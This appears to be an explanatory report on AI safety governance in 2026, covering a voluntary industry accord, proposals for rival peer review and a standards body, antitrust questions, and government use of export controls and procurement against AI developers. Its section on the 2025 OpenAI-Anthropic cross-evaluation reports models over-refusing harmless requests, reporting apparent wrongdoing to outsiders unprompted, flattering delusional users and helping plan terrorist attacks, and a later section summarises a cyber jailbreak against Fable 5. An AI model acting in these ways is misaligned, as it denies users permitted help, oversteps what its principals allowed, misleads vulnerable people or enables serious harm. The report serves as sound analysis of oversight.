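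The biggest gap may be that AI auditors have no common standard like the rules financial auditors apply to every listed company's accounts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems built from several components, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. About two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor. Under the accord, the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An alarm that monitors only one of five routes to the internet would pass if the company meant it to monitor only that one.

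Meta's history shows how outside audits can go wrong. An FTC settlement required the company, then called Facebook, to have outsiders assess its privacy controls every two years. The assessor, the accounting firm PwC, concluded that the controls were effective from February 2015 to February 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about its users. In 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion, ordered it to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and gained the power to approve and remove the outside assessor. When Zuckerberg drafted the accord, he had therefore worked for years under something close to the four layers, except that a regulator could dismiss the privacy auditor.

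The accord also leaves the companies to decide how much access auditors get. An auditor who reads only the documents managers choose will mostly learn what the managers already believe. American law forbids executives to mislead their financial auditors, and accountants who cannot get the evidence they need are not allowed to give the accounts a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to interview staff and see non-public material such as the inside of the model, training processes, records of decisions and how the company uses its computing power. Companies worry that such access could leak their secrets, so the most sensitive material might stay on the premises, where a few auditors could read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

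How much an audit can prove depends on this access. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly comment on a particular system. The next level requires more access and a review of the whole company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier. At the top level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, so a company cannot currently buy an audit that would prove its honesty. The accord does not specify a level, so one company could meet its promise with a much shallower audit than another's.

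The board committee will see the auditor's report, but the accord does not require anyone to show it to customers, officials or the public. The signatories nevertheless expect the four layers to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Investors can read a financial auditor's opinion in a company's annual report, but an AI company's customers may have only a press release. Publishing the full report would be unwise, since a list of weak alarms would help an attacker, but a company could publish a summary and give the full report to its board and perhaps to a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A developer can update a model the day after the auditor leaves, whereas financial accounts cover a year that is already over.

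The accord is weakest on what happens after an audit finds a problem. The committee must ensure that the company fixes it, but has no deadline for doing so, and the company need not keep the model off the market in the meantime. In finance, an auditor who finds a serious weakness in a large company's financial controls must say so in a published opinion. If an auditor finds a significant illegal act and the board fails to deal with it, the Securities and Exchange Commission must be notified within days. An AI auditor could resign if a company ignored its warnings, but nobody would have to explain the resignation to the public.

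Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect financial auditors and punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. This would help with lazy or deferential auditors, but it would do less about a company that ignores a good auditor, because a private body cannot order a developer to withdraw a model.

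Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might do so, and more auditing would bring them more work. But most of the paper's proposals are already normal in finance, so they are hard to dismiss as self-interest. Financial auditing also gives reason to keep expectations modest. The accounting firm KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed in March 2023, even though all these rules were in force.

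### How people received the accord

Besides calling the accord "morally binding", Trump described it as "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Speaker Johnson came closer to the text when he called it a statement of principles and voluntary commitments by the industry (NDTV Profit, 2026).

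Executives defended the accord as a first step. "The idea isn't that this is the only thing that we will ever do," Zuckerberg told reporters, calling it an accord that the whole industry could accept. Amodei also called it "a start", but he probably had a different goal in mind. He had argued for government guardrails as well as a slower pace, and he told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". David Sacks, by contrast, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as declaring the job done.

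Democrats in Congress criticized the accord. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about AI's risks. Maurice Mitchell, who directs the left-wing Working Families Party, said the public could not trust "a multi-billion dollar AI industry to regulate itself". In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

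Critics mainly object that the promises are voluntary. A law requiring the same controls and audits would resolve that objection, but it would still have to specify who picks the auditor and what the auditor checks. Otherwise, companies could comply without becoming much safer.

The accord says the outside auditor is supposed to be independent and does not mention companies examining one another, but Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than companies assessing only their own. He may have been thinking of the regular meetings on standards. However, the accord does not define "independent" or expressly stop a company from choosing a rival as its evaluator.

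## Proposals for companies to test one another and set common standards

Two months before he signed the accord, Elon Musk was asking AI companies to check each other's models. He described the idea in an interview that The Economist published on 23 July 2026, and raised it again on 14 September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had proposed a more formal system on 14 July, in which a standards body with its own staff would test new models. Under both plans, someone outside the company would examine a model before its public release, which the accord does not guarantee.

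### Musk's peer review

As a first step, Musk wanted the leading companies to immediately begin holding calls every few weeks about safety and security problems, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Musk's xAI is not a member, so the calls would mostly add him to discussions his rivals were already having. The accord's promise of regular meetings may have the same effect.

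Before launching a model, a company would also give its rivals access to it for a week or two, which the Forum's members do not do. Each rival would run its own safety tests through an API, a connection that lets a program send requests to a model and receive answers, so it would never hold the weights. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026), Musk thought these tests could quickly reveal dangers involving biological weapons, nuclear weapons or deliberate deception, because a company's own tests can have blind spots.

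If the developer did not fix a problem, its rivals would warn the public. Musk expected the risk of lawsuits or prosecution to deter developers from ignoring such warnings. This is plausible, because a company that launched a model after a specific warning would struggle to argue in court that nobody had foreseen the danger.

Under the plan, officials would get involved last. Musk told The Economist that a company's failure to deal with serious concerns "would be the moment for government to step in", according to CNA. The government's role is the vaguest part of the plan, because officials would have to use a power meant for something else or ask the company to wait.

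In September Musk named the companies he wanted to take part: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese developers. He conceded that the method might be imperfect and that his rivals had not agreed to it, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. None appears to have agreed since.

Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen outside evaluators instead. Two days before Musk spoke, Dario Amodei promised an evaluation team desks and badges at Anthropic and access to the company's training and safety procedures. According to Ough (2026) in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, the team could publish its main findings without Anthropic editing them. Musk and Sam Altman expressed support within hours of Amodei's promise.

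In November OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations. Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with this limited access, assessors can see things that a rival using an API would not, such as how staff respond to a failed test.

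### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The nearest precedent for Musk's plan dates from June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), compares four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

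The researchers wanted to know what harmful things a model would try to do if it had the chance. Starting from 250 prompts, they had a version of Claude invent situations, play users, and hold long conversations with each model. The scores on helping with misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 graded the transcripts, usually without any indication of which model was being tested. Each company had switched off some of its external safety filters for the other, so the results describe the models more than the products people use.

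No model was "egregiously misaligned", but all of them did worrying things in the simulations:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more.
- Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up encouraging a user who seemed delusional.
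- All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, Claude Opus 4 slightly more than the rest.
- o3 refused harmless requests too readily in about 4% of conversations, against less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Overall, Anthropic rated o3 at least as well aligned as its own models. The summary of its report groups o4-mini with o3, but a later passage groups it with the weaker models.

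OpenAI (2025) tested Claude in parallel. It found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. Both companies found reasoning models harder to jailbreak than general chat models such as GPT-4.1, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

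The exercise shows that competitors can find real faults in each other's models and publish them, and Anthropic wrote that it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. But the exercise was much easier than what Musk proposes. All the models were already on the market, so no finding could delay a launch. The companies also exchanged results before publishing, and they had about two months between the start of testing and the reports, while Musk would allow a week or two.

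Some technical limits would carry over to his plan. Anthropic's tools did not work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, so the researchers left it out. They also could not use tests that require a model's private reasoning. The scores depended heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of prompts, so the researchers treated only clear differences between models as meaningful. Five companies using their own tests might therefore disagree about the same model without any of them being wrong.

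### Hassabis's standards body

A permanent body with common tests would help with that problem. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. Developers would at first share new models for review voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained that the reviews could later become a condition of entering the market. If testers found major risks, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

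The government would oversee the body, and the industry would pay for most of it because testing needs expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. Hassabis wanted independent experts and representatives of open-source developers to work there. He hoped it would be running by the end of 2026.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was soon considering a similar agency that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump to advise against it. Officials drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but it stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. This account comes from anonymous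 sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, as summarised by 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for a standards body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. By 24 September the companies had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that the government would not oversee it.

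The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI. They had discussed possible leaders, including Condoleezza Rice, who has since joined the government's Super Intelligence Force. They had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

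The companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December or given any public sign of dropping the plan. Five days after the report, all three signed Zuckerberg's accord, which also promises to set standards. He may therefore have replaced a body he disliked with meetings he found easier to accept. The accord's signatories will probably reach their deadline for hiring auditors before the authority that would accredit those auditors exists.

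Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair. He planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December he backed AI principles that King Charles presented in London. The principles call for developers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

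### How FINRA and the nuclear institute get their power

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation, and licenses people who sell securities. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that members' fees fund FINRA. Its power comes from federal securities law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that leaves or is expelled loses most of its business.

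FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. If a firm breaks a rule, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA imposed its largest fine, $57 million, on the trading app Robinhood. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from using a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body that wanted to keep a model off the market would probably need a similar government check on its decisions.

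The American nuclear industry offers a closer parallel to peer review. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of institute staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spends around two weeks inspecting each site. They watch how people work, compare it with best practice elsewhere and give the plant a grade. The institute keeps its reports confidential, but the industry's chief executives learn how each other's plants did.

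INPO cannot issue fines. Operators listen to it partly because federal rules require them to carry insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer makes INPO membership a condition of coverage and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. They also listen because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut a plant down.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much the regulator matters. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left, as Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). His title refers to the companies' belief that an accident at one plant could ruin them all.

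This is what stands behind the two existing systems and the AI proposals:

| System | Must companies join? | Who approves the standards? | What can happen to a company that ignores them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, by law | The SEC | A fine, suspension or expulsion |
| INPO | In practice, because of insurance | The industry | A poor grade and higher premiums; the regulator can close the plant |
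| Musk's peer review | No | Nobody; each rival uses its own tests | A public warning, then unspecified government action |
| Hassabis's proposal | Not at first | The new body, under federal oversight | Possibly loss of access to the market, at a later stage |
| Planned Standards Authority | Undecided | The new body | Not yet set out |

The authority that the three companies are planning would be structured like FINRA but lack the law that makes FINRA effective. Hassabis's original version is closer to FINRA, but Congress would have to act before membership could be compulsory. Musk's plan would have less leverage over companies than INPO does, because no law requires AI developers to insure against the harm their models cause, and some insurers have been trying to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies.

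In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that outside testers can find faults, but that changing what companies do also takes measurement standards, a way to report failed checks and a duty to fix them. FINRA's record shows that legal powers are not enough. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction.

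### A scale for safeguard failures

Testers will need a way to rate how serious a problem is. In mid-2026, AI companies agreed to develop a shared severity scale for safeguard failures, cases in which someone gets a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Without a shared scale, a rival company testing a chatbot could describe swearing and help with making a biological weapon in the same terms.

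Software security has had a common scale for rating the severity of flaws for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System scores a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage could follow, and companies use the scores to decide what to repair first. An AI scale would probably also have to account for how much the model's answer adds to what a person could find elsewhere, and whether the failure occurs once or every time.

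People using the same scale can still give different ratings. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 59 users of the software scale to rate the same flaws a second time, and 68% of them changed their severity ratings. Developers have another reason to disagree, because the company whose safeguards failed will want a low score. An independent scorer would help, as would a rule on what each score requires, for example that a company must tell the government about anything above 7.

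### Secrets and rivalry

Companies might refuse to show rivals an unreleased model because doing so would reveal too much. API access protects the weights, as it did in 2025, but a rival would still learn what the model can do and could plan its own launch accordingly. It could also use the model's answers to train its own. WIRED reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for allegedly breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety evaluations.

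Contracts and logs could limit such misuse among American companies but would be much harder to enforce against the Chinese developers Musk wants to include. In April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were reportedly working together to stop Chinese groups copying their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The White House wants American agencies to see new models before even the British institute does, so it is unlikely to welcome early Chinese access.

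Rivals also have mixed motives when they test each other's models. xAI might exaggerate a fault in an OpenAI model to delay it, or OpenAI and Google might be lenient with each other because each will soon need the other's approval. Musk's plan partly addresses the first problem, because a rival can only raise concerns and the developer still decides when to launch. A company that raised false alarms would also lose credibility. Leniency is harder to detect, because a tester could report no faults after either a careful test or a cursory one.

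The 2025 results are mildly encouraging. Anthropic praised o3, criticised GPT-4.1 and reported faults in its own models, but it had no launch to delay and little to lose. Nuclear operators were also in an easier position than AI companies, because most of them did not compete for customers when they set up INPO. A standards body could reduce the problem by choosing the tests and having two or three rivals run them separately. Independent evaluators could do the same work without a rival's goodwill, although they would still need the developer to give them access.

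### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a classic violation. Good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bids was justified because competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings.

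In a September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down and citing the executives' public statements as evidence.

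Antitrust lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had made trouble for themselves by talking about a slowdown, when they could have talked about developing safety protocols together, with later releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are protected by law. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports both views.

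Under Bergmayer's distinction, a call about a security flaw carries little antitrust risk if nobody discusses prices or launch dates. Peer review is also fairly safe as long as each company decides for itself whether to launch. It would be much riskier if the companies agreed not to release any model until rivals had approved it. The slowdown that Hassabis's body could coordinate would raise the same problem, though government supervision might help. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust case about conduct that the SEC already closely regulated. The three companies would give up much of that protection by going ahead without the government.

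Officials have given the companies little reassurance. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that in October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging". From the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and argued that companies could hold safety talks without an exemption. They are probably right about testing and incident reports, but companies would be unwise to try a joint limit on development without a law that allows it.

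### Smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few companies deciding who writes them. His concern has some basis, because the planned authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would reportedly stay outside the first round, but could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. They might then have to meet rules that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written to fit their own products.

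As with the August framework, the companies with the most at stake are those about to catch up with the leaders, and they would need a vote on the standards before those standards apply to them. Hassabis's plan to include open-source representatives would help if those representatives had real power. American law also offers some protection against a rigged standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipe. The Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of them, but the plastic-pipe maker had to wait almost eight years for that ruling.

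## How the government gains compliance without a licensing law

Under the industry's own plans, a standards body or a rival company could warn the public about a dangerous model but could not keep it off the market. In June 2026, federal officials kept three models from most of their users, although no statute lets them require licenses for models. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving an export-control letter, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In March 2026, the Pentagon had used its purchasing powers against Anthropic in a dispute over what the company's models would refuse to do.

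Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, linked these powers to the voluntary framework at a House hearing in July. He said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). Section 3(c) of that order, the clause against mandatory licensing, does not limit those tools.

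| Power | Legal basis | What officials need | How fast it can work | Where a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | A national security or foreign policy reason to require a licence | The same day | Inside the Commerce Department; in court only on narrow grounds |
| Ordinary purchasing | Contract terms and procurement law | A decision that the contract no longer serves the government | Days | Claims under the contract, mostly for money |
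| Supply chain designation | Two statutes, 41 U.S.C. 4713 and 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A written finding of risk, with no milder measure reasonably available | Days, if officials declare the matter urgent | A federal appeals court or district court, depending on the statute |
| Informal request | None | Nothing | A phone call | Usually nowhere, unless the request carries a threat |

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

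Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards against hacking, and gave a smaller group Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In it, Lutnick said the company would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and could face civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody that night.

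Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new releases. It wanted any government power to block models to come from a statute and follow a process "grounded in technical facts".

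*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents Anthropic's account alongside a very different one from David Sacks. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had something to lose by reporting the jailbreak, though it also trains its own models.

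Kessler told the House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done it, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the emergency is hard to understand, unless officials believed that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Anthropic was reporting a favourable opinion of its own safeguards, and CAISI's assessment is not public.

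Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, citing "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He lifted the rest on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then it had added a classifier, a program that screens requests, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

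Anthropic also promised to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials "on protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes that wording from Lutnick's letter. The commitment covers future models as well as the two that officials had restricted. No law requires a developer to work with the government on its releases, but Anthropic accepted the commitment while it needed the department's permission to sell its best products.

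### An export without a shipment

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could have military uses. The department normally does so through published rules. In urgent cases, it can send one company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction and takes effect without a comment period.

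Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and it covered almost every foreigner. Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates the need for a licence.

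Lutnick cited two provisions, and neither fits very well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one is a regulation on military intelligence in a defined group of countries that includes China and Russia, yet the letter also applied to a hospital in Canada. The other lets officials impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Congress told officials to identify those technologies through an interagency process with a chance for public comment. The department asked for comments on AI as a broad category in 2018, but it is debatable whether that is enough for a 2026 letter about two models.

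A more basic question is what Anthropic was exporting. The model's weights are the easiest case because they are plainly technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein notes that these engineers might include the people needed to fix the fault.

A second possibility is that the model's answers count as the export. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" for developing or using controlled items. That could include a working cyberattack but hardly an everyday answer such as a recipe, so this theory supports a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters cannot separate controlled answers from ordinary ones.

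The broadest theory treats any use of the model as an export, which conflicts with the department's own past positions. In a 2016 rule, it explained that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a "release" of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The department's best counterargument is that using a model allows distillation, in which a rival asks it huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that an engineer can painstakingly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

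*The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, makes the practical objection that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That is a good argument about open models, but Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint for Fable, so a single letter could make it unavailable worldwide in one evening.

### What the 2018 act leaves for the courts

Companies normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge an agency's decision in court, but in the 2018 act Congress exempted the department's export functions from that law's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have complained to a judge that the letter lacked reasons, was issued without public comment or rested on a poor evaluation.

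It could have appealed inside the department, but such appeals go to the under secretary, then Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss.

Some claims can still reach a court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear to keep judges from hearing constitutional claims, so a company could argue that officials had punished it for its speech. It could also argue that the department had acted entirely outside its powers, but that argument seldom succeeds, and the Supreme Court called it "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in a 2025 nuclear waste case. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing maker argued that the department had no authority to blacklist it over human rights. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the company because it had not shown that officials broke a clear and mandatory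 limit.

This greatly affects the argument about what counts as an export. Under ordinary review, a judge might well agree that chatting with Fable is not a "release" of technology. Under the narrow review still available, Anthropic would have to show that the department's interpretation was obviously beyond its powers, not just wrong, and a novel question about AI is unlikely to have an obvious answer.

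A company could also ignore the letter and defend itself if the government brought a case. It would get a hearing before a civil penalty and a trial before a criminal one. But an individual who wilfully violates the act can go to prison for up to 20 years, so few executives would settle a legal question this way.

One user, Legion Legaltech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that the law protects Fable's output as informational material. The controls ended a week later, which removed most of the reason for a judge to decide the case.

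### GPT-5.6 and the power to ask

OpenAI did not get a letter of this kind. On 24 June Sam Altman told employees that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of partners and would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which drew on The Information. The request came out of talks with the White House offices of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. OpenAI had already told senior officials about its plan for a limited release when Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

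The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI said publicly that the step was temporary and that this degree of government involvement should not become permanent. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported that Altman did not object to extensive testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." General release followed on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

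Officials needed no legal power for any of this. They can make a request without a finding of danger, and it leaves little record for a court to examine. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can generally challenge only an agency's final action with legal consequences, and a phone call that leaves the company free to refuse does not usually qualify. Requests are therefore the hardest of the government's tools to challenge, even though they have the least legal force.

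OpenAI may have thought a short delay was reasonable. It said a staged release was the best path to broader availability, and it was helping officials develop a repeatable process for future models. But the secretary who phoned Altman had cut off OpenAI's main competitor less than two weeks earlier, which gave OpenAI a reason to comply even if he did not mention it.

### The Pentagon as a customer

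The government's ordinary power over a supplier is to stop buying from it. Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

The government can normally cancel a federal contract for its own convenience. The supplier can then recover its costs and a fair profit on work already done, but not the profit it expected from the rest, and courts seldom overturn a cancellation unless officials acted in bad faith. The Supreme Court also held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that officials may not cancel a contract to punish a contractor for its opinions. If the Pentagon had just bought its AI elsewhere, Anthropic would have had little to complain about. Writing for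 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) sensibly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military depending on a supplier needs to know which lawful uses that supplier might block.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that all federal agencies were to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence contractors were to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that officials had previously associated with foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

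A designation hurts a company more than losing a contract does, because it also affects the company's other customers. A contractor that builds aircraft software for the Pentagon has to check whether Claude helped write any of it. But the legal power was narrower than the announcement implied. Government lawyers conceded in the California case that the designation at issue did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A contractor who had seen only the social media posts would have had good reason to drop Anthropic altogether.

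Hegseth used two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713), covers a wider range of information technology and refers to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Under the second statute, officials normally give the supplier notice and 30 days to respond. They can act first and complete these steps later if they find an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth did.

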